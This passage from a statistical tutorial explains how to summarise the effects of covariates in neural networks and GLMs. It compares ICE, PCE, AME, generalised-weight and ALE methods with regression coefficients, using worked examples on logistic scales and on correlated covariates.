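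Centred curves can meet at both ends and still differ in between, so the plot has to show the whole curve. For the two-node function centred at x = 0, the curve for z = 0 reaches 1.82 at x = 1 and 3.81 at x = 2, while the curve for z = 1 reaches 2.31 and 3.81 at the same points. An analyst who compared only x = 0 and x = 2, or who used a step of two from zero, would find identical effects and miss the interaction.

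An ICE plot with a thousand overlapping curves can be unreadable, and parts of each curve may describe people unlike any in the data. Goldstein and colleagues mark the observed value on each curve with a dot, so readers can see how far the rest of the curve is from that person's actual data.

### PCE plots at fixed values of another covariate

McInerney and Burke draw a few averaged curves instead. To see whether the effect of x depends on a second covariate, the analyst sets that covariate to the same value in every row, computes the PCE plot for x, and repeats with another value. McInerney and Burke suggest zero and one for a binary covariate, and one standard deviation below and above the mean for a continuous one. They use this method to compare the effect of age for smokers and non-smokers.

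If x and z don't interact, the plots for different values of z are identical, because the prediction is g(x) + h(z) and the PCE is g(x + d) − g(x) whatever the value of z. For the two-node function, the middle columns of the table give the plots for z = 0, which rises and then falls, and z = 1, which falls throughout. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, plots with X₃ one standard deviation below and above its mean would be horizontal lines at about −5 and +5 for a one-unit step.

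These plots keep the units and interpretation of a regression coefficient, but the analyst has to choose the second covariate. An interaction with any other covariate stays hidden in the average. Plotting the effect at only two values of the chosen covariate can also miss an interaction with it. If the effect of age were strongest at a medium BMI and equally weak at low and high BMI, the plots at one standard deviation either side of the mean would look the same. ICE curves are a sensible check because their shapes would still differ.

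### How straight is the step?

A forward difference gives the exact change between two points without any information about the path between them. A change of 10 over five years of age doesn't imply a change of 2 in each year. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore proposed a non-linearity measure (NLM) to report with each forward difference. For a change in one covariate,

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + td) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + td) − m]² dt

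The variable t runs from 0 to 1 along the step, s(t) is the height of the secant, and m is the average prediction along the step. The top integral measures how far the prediction deviates from the secant, and the bottom integral measures how far it deviates from m. The NLM is built like R², the share of variation that a regression explains. An NLM of 1 means the prediction follows the secant exactly, and a negative value means a horizontal line at m would fit better than the secant.

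For f(x) = x², a step from 0 to 1 has an NLM of 0.625 because the curve bends noticeably. A step from 10 to 11 has an NLM of 0.999 because the curve is almost straight there. A step from −1 to 1, where the fall and the rise cancel, has an NLM of −5.

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest treating values of zero or below as non-linear. An analyst can also choose a threshold, say 0.9, and look for the longest step that keeps the measure above it. If the prediction doesn't change along the step, both integrals are zero and the measure is undefined.

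fmeffects, the R package by Löwe and colleagues, reports the NLM for each row and its average. When they raised the temperature by 5 °C and lowered humidity by 10 percentage points together, the average NLM was only 0.36. Part of that is due to the random forest, which predicts in small jumps that no straight line fits well. A smooth network would probably score higher on the same data.

In the same example, averaging could hide interactions. The combined change had an AME of 414, close to the sum of the separate AMEs for temperature (307) and humidity (108). Löwe and colleagues take this to mean that there is no additional interaction on average. But interactions on individual days could have opposite signs and cancel, just as effects can. The NLM doesn't help here, since it describes the path within a row, not the differences between rows.

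### An AME for each subgroup

Where effects vary, several averages can be more useful than one. Scholbeck and colleagues compute conditional AMEs in three steps.

1. Compute the forward difference for every row.
2. Fit a regression tree that predicts these differences from the covariates. The tree splits the rows at a threshold, such as a temperature of 16 °C, chosen so that the differences within each part are as similar as possible, and then splits the parts again.
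3. Average the differences within each final group.

The bicycle-hire figures of +728 and −196 came from this procedure, with the tree limited to two groups. The standard deviation of the forward differences was 611 across all days, and 437 and 355 within the two groups. The effect therefore varies less within each group than across all days, but it still varies a lot.

In the Boston data, one additional room per home raised the predicted median value by $5,430 on average, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.68. A tree with four groups isolated 113 areas, defined by limits on the number of rooms and on the share of lower-status residents, where the average was $6,790 and the coefficient of variation was 0.31. Splitting can also leave a group in which the effect varies more than it does overall. The effect of a five-unit fall in the crime rate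 had a coefficient of variation of 0.32 overall and at most 0.06 in two of the three groups, but 0.65 in the third, which contained the 30 areas with the most crime.

A tree can also miss an interaction. In the two-node function with all four combinations of x and z equally common, the AME is 1.90 both among rows with z = 0 and among rows with z = 1. A single split on z would therefore show no difference, although z changes the effect at both values of x. The tree has to split on x first. Löwe and colleagues list instability as another limitation, because small changes in the data can produce different groups.

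### Work on conditional effects in 2026

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls it "aggregation bias" when an average obscures effects that differ because of interactions. Several methods address this by drawing separate curves for separate regions of the data. In these methods, the tree has to explain a whole curve for each row, instead of the single difference it explains in conditional AMEs.

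*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds a prediction model from such curves. Each covariate has its own tree, which may split only on the other covariates, so the splits are used only for interactions and any curvature in the covariate itself stays visible in the curve. To choose a split, the method centres each row's ICE curve and measures how far the curves typically lie from their average. It keeps the split that reduces this distance most, if the reduction is large enough.

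On hourly bicycle-hire data, the method draws two curves for the effect of the hour, one for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m., the effect is +246 hires on a working day and −122 on a day off. A single curve would average the commuting peak with the quiet weekend morning.

The paper also tested whether such regions are stable. Across 24 data sets with 376 covariates in total, five refits on different parts of the data gave the same answer on whether to split a covariate's effect in 77 per cent of cases, and the same entire tree in 71 per cent. The regions are reasonably stable, but for more than a quarter of the covariates they depend on which rows the analyst has.

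In a user study, 25 people answered 54 per cent of questions correctly using the conditional curves and 34 per cent using a main curve with heatmaps of pairwise interactions. All participants saw the two displays in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gap. Still, the result supports drawing an interaction as a few labelled curves, as McInerney and Burke do with their split PCE plots.

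*GRANITE* (2026) reports another benefit of splitting, using bicycle-hire data. PD curves for temperature and humidity differed at low and high values from curves that average only over rows observed near each value. After a split by hour and temperature, the two kinds of curve nearly matched within each region.

### Should anyone report a single global number?

Scholbeck and colleagues consider a global average marginal effect (AME) misleading for a non-linear model, because it may describe no part of the data well and may even be zero when every individual effect is large. They recommend conditional AMEs instead.

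A defender of the AME can reply that regression coefficients have the same weakness. When the true relationship is nonlinear, a linear model still produces one coefficient, which is also an average. McInerney and Burke note this in the insurance data, where the linear coefficient for BMI roughly averages an effect that varies strongly with BMI. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, a linear regression without an interaction term would also give X₂ a coefficient near zero.

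Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, works out what kind of average the coefficient is. With a single covariate, it is a weighted average of the slopes of the true curve, as Shlomo Yitzhaki showed in 1996. The weights are largest at the covariate's mean and shrink to zero at the ends of its range. With control variables, groups in which the covariate varies more also get more weight. The coefficient equals this weighted average exactly if the covariate's average is a linear function of the controls. Otherwise the weighted average shrinks towards zero and the coefficient generally includes a bias term.

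The linear coefficient and the AME both average the slope, but they weight it differently. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the expected response is x³. The slope is 3x², which is steepest at the ends. The derivative AME gives every value of x equal weight and equals 1, while the linear coefficient gives the ends little weight and equals 0.6. A network's AME can therefore differ from a linear model's coefficient even when both models describe the same data and both calculations are correct.

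Statisticians disagree about which weights are best. Kunievsky defends the regression weights partly because, when the noise is equally large everywhere, they give the average that can be estimated most precisely among a broad class of weighted averages. *Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (2021) also recommends weights that adapt to the data for a first look at a main effect. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) still gives more weight to typical values of the covariate within each group, but then weights the groups by their size. The ordinary AME is the simplest to describe, since it counts each row once.

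The reply works against anyone who would reject the AME but keep the linear coefficient. Still, neither number is informative when effects differ widely. With a network, the analyst can check whether they do, because the forward differences for all rows are already available. The summary table in fmeffects prints their standard deviation and quartiles next to each AME. For one extra degree in the bicycle-hire data, the AME is 58 hires, the standard deviation is 165, and the middle half of the days ranges from 20 fewer hires to 108 more, so 58 describes most days poorly. If the quartiles were close together, the AME could be read much like a coefficient.

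## How do these summaries compare with the coefficients of a generalised linear model?

In a linear model, the PCE divided by its step, the AME per unit and the regression coefficient are equal. For age in the insurance data, each is $257 a year. In other GLMs and in networks, the three usually differ, sometimes even when two models make identical predictions.

The agreement holds only if the covariate appears once in the formula. Suppose the expected response is 2x + 0.5x² plus terms in other covariates. Neither 2 nor 0.5 is the effect of one more unit, because x can't rise while x² stays fixed. The PCE with d = 1 is 2.5 + x, which combines the two terms because the calculation changes x wherever it occurs. Software can get this wrong if it treats x and x² as unrelated columns. Norton, Wang and Ai warn in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that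 two commands in the statistics program Stata gave wrong marginal effects for this reason, both for squares and for products of covariates.

### From log-odds to probabilities

In logistic regression, a coefficient β is a constant change in log-odds. The slope of the probability p is

dp/dx = βp(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With β = 0.8, the slope is therefore 0.20 at p = 0.5 but only 0.072 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9.

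A full one-unit step gives somewhat different numbers. It raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.690, an increase of 0.190, and a probability of 0.1 to 0.198, an increase of 0.098. From 0.9 the increase is 0.052, about half as much as from 0.1, although the slopes at the two points are equal.

The odds ratio stays constant, so each extra unit of x multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^0.8 = 2.23. Norton and colleagues note that researchers often read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The two are close when the outcome is rare. In this example, one extra unit of x raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.022, which is 2.2 times as high, but it raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.690, only 1.38 times as high.

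The derivative AME of a logistic regression is β times the average of p(1 − p), so it is at most a quarter of the coefficient in size. *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models* (Chen, Martin and Wooldridge, 2025) gives the general formula for models that pass a weighted sum of covariates through a fixed function. The averaging factor is the same for every continuous covariate, so the ratio of two AMEs equals the ratio of the two coefficients. But the size of an AME depends on the people in the data. A coefficient of 0.8 gives an AME of 0.20 if everyone has a probability of 0.5, and 0.016 if everyone has a probability of 0.02.

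The conversion is simpler with a logarithmic link. If a covariate has a coefficient of 0.1 in a Poisson regression, a one-unit increase in it raises every expected count by 10.5 per cent, so the PCE for one unit is 10.5 per cent of the height of the PD curve.

### Interactions that exist on one scale only

Suppose the log-odds are 0.8x in group A and 0.8x − 2.2 in group B. One more unit of x adds 0.8 to the log-odds in both groups, so there is no interaction on that scale. On the probability scale, however, the two groups' PCE curves with d = 1 look quite different.

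| Starting x | PCE in group A | PCE in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.127 |

At x = 0 the effect is twice as large in group A as in group B, while at x = 3 it is four times as large in group B. Group A starts at a probability of 0.5 and soon approaches 1, where the logistic curve flattens. Group B starts at 0.1 and reaches the steep middle of the curve later.

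Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, drew economists' attention to this problem. They showed that the interaction effect in a non-linear model can even have the opposite sign to the marginal effect of the interaction term. For a logistic regression with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and a coefficient β₁₂ on the product x₁x₂, Norton and colleagues give the interaction on the probability scale as

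β₁₂ p(1 − p) + (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(β₂ + β₁₂x₁) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is the rate at which the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ rises. Without a product term, β₁₂ is zero and the expression reduces to β₁β₂ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). If both coefficients are positive, raising either covariate strengthens the other's effect where p is below 0.5 and weakens it where p is above 0.5.

Ai and Norton found 72 articles published in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000 that used interaction terms in non-linear models, and none interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly.

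Policy evaluations can have the same problem. A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, by Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, plots an example using probit regression, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Before the policy, the weighted sum is X in the untreated group and X + 2 in the treated group. After the policy, it is 1 higher in both groups. At X = −2, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.16 in the untreated group and from 0.50 to 0.84 in the treated group. The treated group's increase is about 21 percentage points larger, although the model has no interaction term.

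This matters for the PCE plots that McInerney and Burke split by a second covariate. Their condition for no interaction is that the prediction has the form g(x) + h(z). When the prediction is a probability, even an ordinary logistic regression with two or more active covariates fails this condition. If the plots for smokers and non-smokers differ, it may be only because smokers start from a higher probability.

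An analyst can check this by converting each row's prediction to log-odds before taking differences and averaging. For a logistic regression without squares or products, the plot is then the same horizontal line, at height βd, in every subgroup. If a network's plots slope, bend or vary between subgroups on this scale, the network differs from that model.

### Which scale answers the question?

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes between "mechanical" interactions, which come from the bend in the logistic curve, and "conceptual" ones, in which the variables really influence each other. In one of his examples, the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ + 0.25x₁x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1.25 to the log-odds when x₂ = 1 and 1.50 when x₂ = 2, so the interaction is positive. In probability, the effect of the same change falls from 0.174 when x₂ = 1 to 0.090 when x₂ = 2.

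Simonsohn advises choosing the scale according to the research question. Suppose a school texts parents whose children miss homework, and researchers want to know whether this helps students with high grades less. If the question is how many more students will get an A, probability is the right scale. The ceiling on grades matters here, because a student who was going to get an A anyway can't gain one. If the researchers use grades only as a proxy for how involved students are in the class, the ceiling is a defect of the measure, and Simonsohn prefers the coefficient.

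His distinction is useful, but the word "mechanical" gives the log-odds scale a special status that the data may not support. An analyst chooses the logistic link, often out of habit, and effects that are additive in log-odds will generally not be additive under another link. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues use more neutral terms, the "scale of estimation" and the "scale of interest".

Averaging an interaction over the data can also hide effects of opposite sign. The econometrician William Greene objected to such averaging in 2010 and recommended plotting the effects instead. Simonsohn illustrates the objection with interaction effects of +0.11 and −0.08 at different values of x₂, which average to +0.015.

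### A logistic regression with a flexible index

The link scale also gives a simple way to describe a network for a yes-or-no response. Economists call the weighted sum in a logistic regression the index. Bergtold and Ramsey (2015), in *Neural Network Estimators of Binary Choice Processes*, show that a network with one hidden layer is a logistic regression with a more flexible index,

log[o/(1 − o)] = γ₀ + Σₖ γₖ φₕ(sₖ)

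where o is the predicted probability and sₖ is the net input of hidden node k. They developed this reading for economic models of choice, where ordinary logistic and probit regressions assume a particular form for people's preferences. They used networks to estimate marginal effects and willingness to pay from a contingent valuation survey, in which people state whether they would pay for something that has no market price, and compared the results with those of the two regressions. Ramsey and Bergtold published a journal version in 2021.

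In a logistic regression with a linear index, the slopes for two covariates have the same ratio for everyone, because the factor p(1 − p) cancels. This ratio gives willingness to pay when it compares the effect of an improvement with the effect of its price. A flexible index allows the ratio to differ from person to person.

The slope of the index is the generalised weight, which Intrator and Intrator (2001), in *Interpreting neural-network results*, used to display the effects of a network's inputs. For covariate j it is

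∂ log[o/(1 − o)] / ∂xⱼ

The generalised weight equals βⱼ in every row of a logistic regression but varies between rows in a network, so the analyst plots one value per row. Under the usual interpretation, given by Zhang in *Neural networks*, a large variance indicates a non-linear effect and values close to zero indicate no effect. Multiplying a generalised weight by o(1 − o) gives the slope in probability, so the same weight can correspond to a large or a small change in risk, depending on the predicted probability o.

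The Intrators worried that these plots might not be reproducible, because training a network can lead to many different solutions. They developed a method to make the interpretation more robust and tested it on simulated data from known models. They concluded that networks fitted with enough regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, can be interpreted reliably. They also applied the method to a network that predicts death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. An earlier version, *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network models* (1997), was a little more cautious, warning that an analyst may misinterpret a network whose approximation to the truth is less robust.

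They also insisted on skip-layer connections, which link each covariate directly to the output. The index then becomes an ordinary weighted sum plus the contribution of the hidden layer, and each generalised weight is a constant βⱼ plus a part that varies. If the hidden layer adds nothing, the network is exactly a logistic regression. The shallow network in McInerney and Burke's formula has no such connections, so it can only approximate a straight line, using the nearly straight middle part of an activation curve.

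### What the infertility network computes

The two-node network that Günther and Fritsch trained on the infertility data shows that generalised weights can reveal a lot but are easy to misread. The table gives the weights into one of the hidden nodes, followed by the generalised weights for the first three women in the data.

| | Age | Births | Induced abortions | Spontaneous abortions | Multiple of node's weights |
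|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into node | −0.118 | 1.766 | −2.200 | −3.369 | 1 |
| Woman 1 | 0.0089 | −0.133 | 0.166 | 0.254 | −0.075 |
| Woman 2 | 0.149 | −2.242 | 2.793 | 4.278 | −1.270 |
| Woman 3 | 0.0004 | −0.0067 | 0.0084 | 0.0129 | −0.004 |

Each woman's row is a multiple of the node's weights, and the other three rows that Günther and Fritsch print follow the same pattern. The other hidden node acts only as a second intercept, so it adds nothing to any slope. That leaves one term in the sum over nodes, so the four slopes always have the same proportions.

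The network therefore depends on the covariates through a single weighted sum. With the signs reversed, so that a higher sum means a higher probability, it is

u = −5.594 + 0.118 × age − 1.766 × births + 2.200 × induced + 3.369 × spontaneous

and the log-odds are −1.796 + 5.141σ(u), where σ is the logistic function. In this special case the input weights do work like regression coefficients, on the scale of u. One spontaneous abortion counts as much as 28.7 years of age for every woman. The fitted network doesn't use the freedom, which a flexible index offers, to let such ratios vary.

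The formula also explains why the third woman's slopes are tiny. Since σ(u) lies between 0 and 1, the predicted probability can't fall below 0.142 or rise above 0.966. Her prediction is 0.143, almost at the lower limit, so small changes in her covariates barely change it.

Günther and Fritsch inferred from the plots of generalised weights that age has no effect, because all its weights are close to zero. But these weights are effects per year, and the women's ages differ by many years. For the second woman, who is 42, the network predicts a probability of 0.620. If she were 32 and otherwise the same, it would predict 0.315. Sampling error could account for this difference, which comes from one fitted network, but the network's prediction clearly depends on age. Günther and Fritsch nevertheless left age out of the network they used to demonstrate confidence intervals.

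They also inferred that induced and spontaneous abortions have non-linear effects, because the variance of these generalised weights is greater than one. But whether the variance exceeds one also depends on the covariate's unit. In the six printed rows, the variance is about 4.0 for spontaneous abortions and 0.005 for age, but the standard deviation is about equal to the mean for all four covariates. This ratio must be the same for all four, because their weights are multiples of one common factor. If the spread is evidence of a non-linear effect of spontaneous abortions, it is equally strong evidence of one for age. The standard deviation divided by the mean is a better guide than the variance, as long as the mean isn't close to zero.

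Four more predictions from the same network show how an interaction can depend on the scale. They are for women aged 22 with one birth and combinations of abortions that do not occur in the data. The table shows the effect of one spontaneous abortion on each scale.

| Scale | No induced abortion | One induced abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.17 | +0.66 |
| Log-odds | +0.97 | +3.18 |
| Weighted sum u | +3.37 | +3.37 |

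The two kinds of abortion interact strongly on the probability scale. The interaction remains after converting to log-odds, so the curve of the logistic output alone does not explain it. On the scale of u, there is no interaction. The network is equivalent to a GLM with an unusual link that flattens out at probabilities of 0.142 and 0.966. Whether the two kinds of abortion interact in this model therefore depends on the scale chosen.

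Derivatives are also a poor summary for a count like this. For the second woman, who has had no spontaneous abortion, the slope in probability is 0.235 × 4.278 = 1.01 per abortion. Treating this slope as the effect of one more abortion would imply a rise of 101 percentage points in her probability. The forward difference is 34 points, from 0.620 to 0.958.

All these probabilities describe the study's sample of 83 cases and 165 controls, not the risk of infertility among women in general. This is a reason to prefer log-odds for some studies. If researchers sample cases and controls at different rates but otherwise at random, the difference in rates shifts everyone's log-odds by the same constant. The generalised weights therefore stay the same, while the AME in probability changes with the share of cases.

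### Averaging before or after the transformation

An analyst who wants a PD curve in log-odds can convert each row's predicted probability to log-odds and then average, or average the probabilities and then convert the average. The results can be very different. Suppose two people have log-odds of −2 and 2, and each rises by 1. Their average log-odds also rise by 1. Their average probability rises from 0.5 (the average of 0.119 and 0.881) to 0.611 (the average of 0.269 and 0.953), so the log-odds of the average probability rise only from 0 to 0.45.

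The gap grows as the people's starting log-odds move further apart. The rise is 0.80 if they start at −1 and 1, but 0.08 if they start at −4 and 4. Only the version that converts each row to log-odds before averaging reproduces the coefficient of a logistic regression.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between regressions. Suppose the two people stand for two equally large groups, and a covariate x takes the values 0 and 1 equally often in both. The coefficient of x is 1 in a logistic regression that includes the group and 0.45 in one that leaves it out, even though x is unrelated to the group and so there is no confounding. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. In a linear regression, leaving out a covariate that is unrelated to x does not change the coefficient of x.

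The AME in probability doesn't have this problem. In the example, it is 0.111 for a one-unit step whether or not the model includes the group. A network often separates people into high and low probabilities more sharply than a logistic regression does, so its average generalised weight can be larger than the logistic coefficient even if both models give the same average change in probability. AMEs in probability are therefore safer for comparing the two. Models with a logarithmic link don't have the problem either, because adding β to the logarithm of every prediction multiplies each prediction, and therefore their average, by e^β.

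### What a linear coefficient estimates when the truth is curved

Analysts often compare a network with a linear regression, and McInerney and Burke draw the linear model's effect as a dashed line across their PCE plots. If the true relationship is curved, the height of that line can depend mainly on a few rows of the data.

*On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics* (Yitzhaki, 1996) showed that the coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring data points. Take four households with incomes of 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Suppose spending on food rises by 0.5 per unit of income between the first two households, by 0.4 between the next two, and by 0.1 between the last two. The regression gives these slopes weights of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.84, so the coefficient is 0.154, much closer to the slope between the two richest households than to the other two slopes. Yitzhaki warned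 that this weighting can be undesirable in studies of welfare, because high-income groups largely determine the result.

For a smooth curve and a covariate X with mean μ, Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, write the weight on the slope at x as

w(x) = E[X − μ | X > x] · P(X > x) / Var(X)

This follows from writing the coefficient as the covariance of X and the response, divided by the variance of X. The curve's height at any point is the sum of the slopes at all smaller values of X, so the slope at x contributes to every observation above x. The covariance multiplies each of those contributions by the observation's distance from the mean of X. The weights on the slopes are positive because the values above x have a higher average than the whole sample. They add up to 1 because a straight line with a slope of 1 must have a coefficient of 1.

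If X is normally distributed, w(x) is the normal density. The linear coefficient then weights each slope in proportion to how often its value of x occurs, as the derivative AME does. For example, if the expected response is x³ and x has a standard normal distribution, the linear coefficient and the derivative AME are both 3. With x spread evenly between −1 and 1, they were 0.6 and 1.

The result extends to several covariates if they are jointly normal. Chen and colleagues use Thomas Stoker's version of it to defend linear regression for yes-or-no responses. Some fitted probabilities may lie below 0 or above 1, but the coefficients can still equal the average effects on the true probability. In their simulations, having most fitted values between 0 and 1 was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good approximation.

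Joint normality is rare in practice, and a variable such as smoking status can't be normal. Chen and colleagues found that, in data on mortgage applications, a linear regression with a full set of interactions gave a notably smaller effect of being white on the chance of approval than logistic and probit regressions did.

Kunievsky shows how large the error in a linear regression coefficient can be when the covariate of interest has a curved relationship with a control. In one simulation, the covariate T equals e^X plus noise, where X is a control spread evenly between 0 and 5. The expected response is T + e^X, so one more unit of T adds 1. A linear regression on T and X gives T a coefficient of 1.997, because the coefficient also includes some of the curved effect of X that the straight-line term misses. In another simulation, T has no effect on the response, but its coefficient is −0.512.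 Kunievsky's simplest remedy is to estimate the average of T at each value of the controls and add that estimate to the regression as another control.

McInerney and Burke expect the PCE of a binary covariate to match its linear coefficient because the covariate has only one step. But the two can differ when the effect varies between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and smoking raises charges by 10 units in the first and by 30 in the second. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second smoke. The PCE is 20. A linear regression that controls for the group weights each group by the variance of smoking within it, 0.25 and 0.09, and gives a coefficient of 15.3.

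### The summaries side by side

The AME and PCE rows in the table refer to their usual form, computed from predictions on the response scale.

| Summary | What stays fixed | Scale | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficient | The other covariates, in a model that adds its terms | Response | Curvature and interactions, which it merges into a weighted average |
| Logistic coefficient | The other covariates in the model | Log-odds | The size of the change in probability, which depends on the starting point |
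| PCE curve | Each row's other covariates, with every row starting from the same x | Response | Differences between rows, and the association between x and the other covariates |
| AME | Each row's other covariates, with each row starting from its own x | Response | How the effect varies, both along x and between rows |
| Generalised weight | The row's other covariates, for a tiny change in x | Log-odds | The effect of a full step, and the size of the change in probability |

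## What goes wrong when covariates are correlated or confounded?

In the insurance data, the PD value at age 18 is the average prediction when every beneficiary's age is set to 18, even for parents of several children. The PCE curve has the same problem because each of its points is the difference between two PD values. A few implausible rows have little effect on an average, but strong correlation between covariates can make most rows implausible.

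When a model includes sex and pregnancy status, setting or shuffling one of those columns produces pregnant men, an example from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

Sometimes arithmetic alone rules out a combination of covariate values. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) uses neural networks and other models to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies fluctuate. The covariates include yesterday's variance and the average variance over the past five days. The five-day average includes yesterday, and a variance can't be negative, so yesterday's variance can't exceed five times that average. A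 PD curve that sets yesterday's variance to 10 in a row with a five-day average of 1 therefore relies on a prediction for an impossible week.

### Predictions where there are no data

Suppose two covariates are always equal, x₁ = x₂, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fitted model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)²

The squared term is zero in every observed row, so the model predicts x₁ whatever the value of c. No comparison of predictions with data can reveal c. But the PD curve for x₁ combines each value of x₁ with every observed value of x₂, which gives

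PD(x) = x + c[(x − ½)² + 1/12]

The slope of this curve is 1 + c(2x − 1). With c = 2, it runs from −1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1. The curve falls until x = 0.25, although the prediction rises steadily with x₁ across the observed rows.

A shallow network can easily contain something similar. Suppose a hidden node has weight w on x₁ and −w on x₂. Because x₁ = x₂ in every observed row, the node's output is constant there and adds only to the intercept. An analyst could change w and the node's output weight γ to almost anything and adjust the intercept γ₀ without changing any fitted prediction. Away from the line x₁ = x₂, the node's contribution can vary by nearly γ. Training minimises errors on observed rows, so only the starting weights, the stopping point and any penalty on large weights limit the node's contribution elsewhere.

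A linear regression also extrapolates, but in a straight line, so its PD slope equals its coefficient however strongly the covariates are correlated. This stability comes from assuming that the same coefficients apply to covariate combinations nobody has observed. If that assumption is false, the PD line is also wrong, and the error isn't visible in the plot.

Hooker and Mentch fitted neural networks and random forests to 200 simulated rows with two covariates that had a correlation of 0.9. The response was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. Predictions from networks with 20 hidden nodes varied much more from one fit to the next at points away from the data than at points close to it. Random forests had a more systematic error. Their predictions depended on x₂ as well as x₁ in the empty corners, where one covariate is high and the other low.

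### Accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve, which stays close to observed rows. Computing it takes five steps.

1. Divide the covariate's range into windows, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row in a window, predict with the covariate at the window's upper end and again at its lower end, and subtract. Leave the row's other covariates unchanged.
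3. Average these differences within the window.
4. Starting from the lowest window, add up the averages.
5. Subtract a constant from the whole curve so that its average over the rows is zero.

If the windows have boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, the formula is

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [NN(bₖ, zᵢ) − NN(bₖ₋₁, zᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum covers the windows up to the one containing x, and the inner sum covers the nₖ rows in window k. zᵢ stands for the other covariates in row i.

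We can calculate the ALE curve for the model with the squared term and c = 2, using four windows of width 0.25. A row with x₁ = x₂ = 0.30 belongs to the window from 0.25 to 0.50. With x₂ fixed at 0.30, the prediction is 0.255 at the lower end of the window and 0.580 at the upper end, a difference of 0.325. For a row with x₁ = x₂ = 0.45, the difference is 0.175. The two differences average 0.25, which divided by the window width gives a slope of 1. When rows are spread evenly across each window, their deviations from this average cancel in the same way, so the ALE curve is the straight line x − ½.

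| Stretch of x₁ | Change in PD curve | Change in ALE curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Both columns add up to 1, so the overall rise of the PD curve would not have revealed the problem.

Apley tested the method on a network with ten hidden nodes. The simulated data had 200 rows scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, and the response was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. In cross-validation the network explained about 97 per cent of the variance, close to the best possible. Across 50 simulated data sets, the ALE curves were always near the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. High predictive accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee accurate PD curves, because cross-validation tests the network only on the kinds of rows that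 occur in the data.

Averaging the predictions of nearby rows would also avoid extrapolation, but it would mix up the two effects, as τ̂ does by comparing rows above and below the median. In Apley's example, the slope for x₁ would be about 1 + 2x instead of 1. In an ALE calculation, both predictions for a row contain the same x₂², so subtracting one from the other removes it.

ALE curves also take little compute. They need two predictions per row regardless of the number of windows, while a PD curve needs one per row for every plotted point. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, divides each continuous covariate into 20 windows. It draws the curves for a survival model on the log-hazard scale, where that model is linear.

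With very narrow windows, the slope of an ALE curve at x is the average slope of the prediction among rows near x. Averaging this slope over all rows gives the derivative AME.

ALE still requires some extrapolation. For the row at 0.30, it used a prediction at x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.30, which is off the line. Borgonovo and colleagues list ALE among the methods that extrapolate, though they note that its evaluation points stay near the data. Narrower windows keep these points closer to the data but contain fewer rows.

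Interactions also make the curve harder to read. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and both covariates are standard normal with correlation ρ. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages zero over all rows, so the PD curve is flat. Among rows with x₁ near x, x₂ averages ρx, so the ALE curve has slope ρx and equals ρ(x² − 1)/2. (Apley's formula omits the division by 2.) But for any single person, the prediction is a straight line in x₁. The ALE curve bends because it averages over different people at different values of x₁, so changing one person's x₁ across its range would not trace the curve.

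Apley calls the choice between the two curves in this example largely academic, since neither should be read on its own when an interaction is so strong. But the choice does matter to a reader who wants something like a coefficient, because a PCE compares the same rows before and after a step of any length, while a long stretch of an ALE curve adds up comparisons made in different groups of rows.

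### When no curve can separate two covariates

Now replace the squared term with a linear one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

This model also predicts x₁ in every observed row. But raising x₁ alone by one unit changes the prediction by 1 + c, so the PD slope, the ALE slope and the AME per unit are all 1 + c. With c = 2, the effect of x₁ is 3 and that of x₂ is −2. With c = −1, x₁ has no effect and x₂ has an effect of 1. Each summary describes its model correctly, and all the models fit the data equally well.

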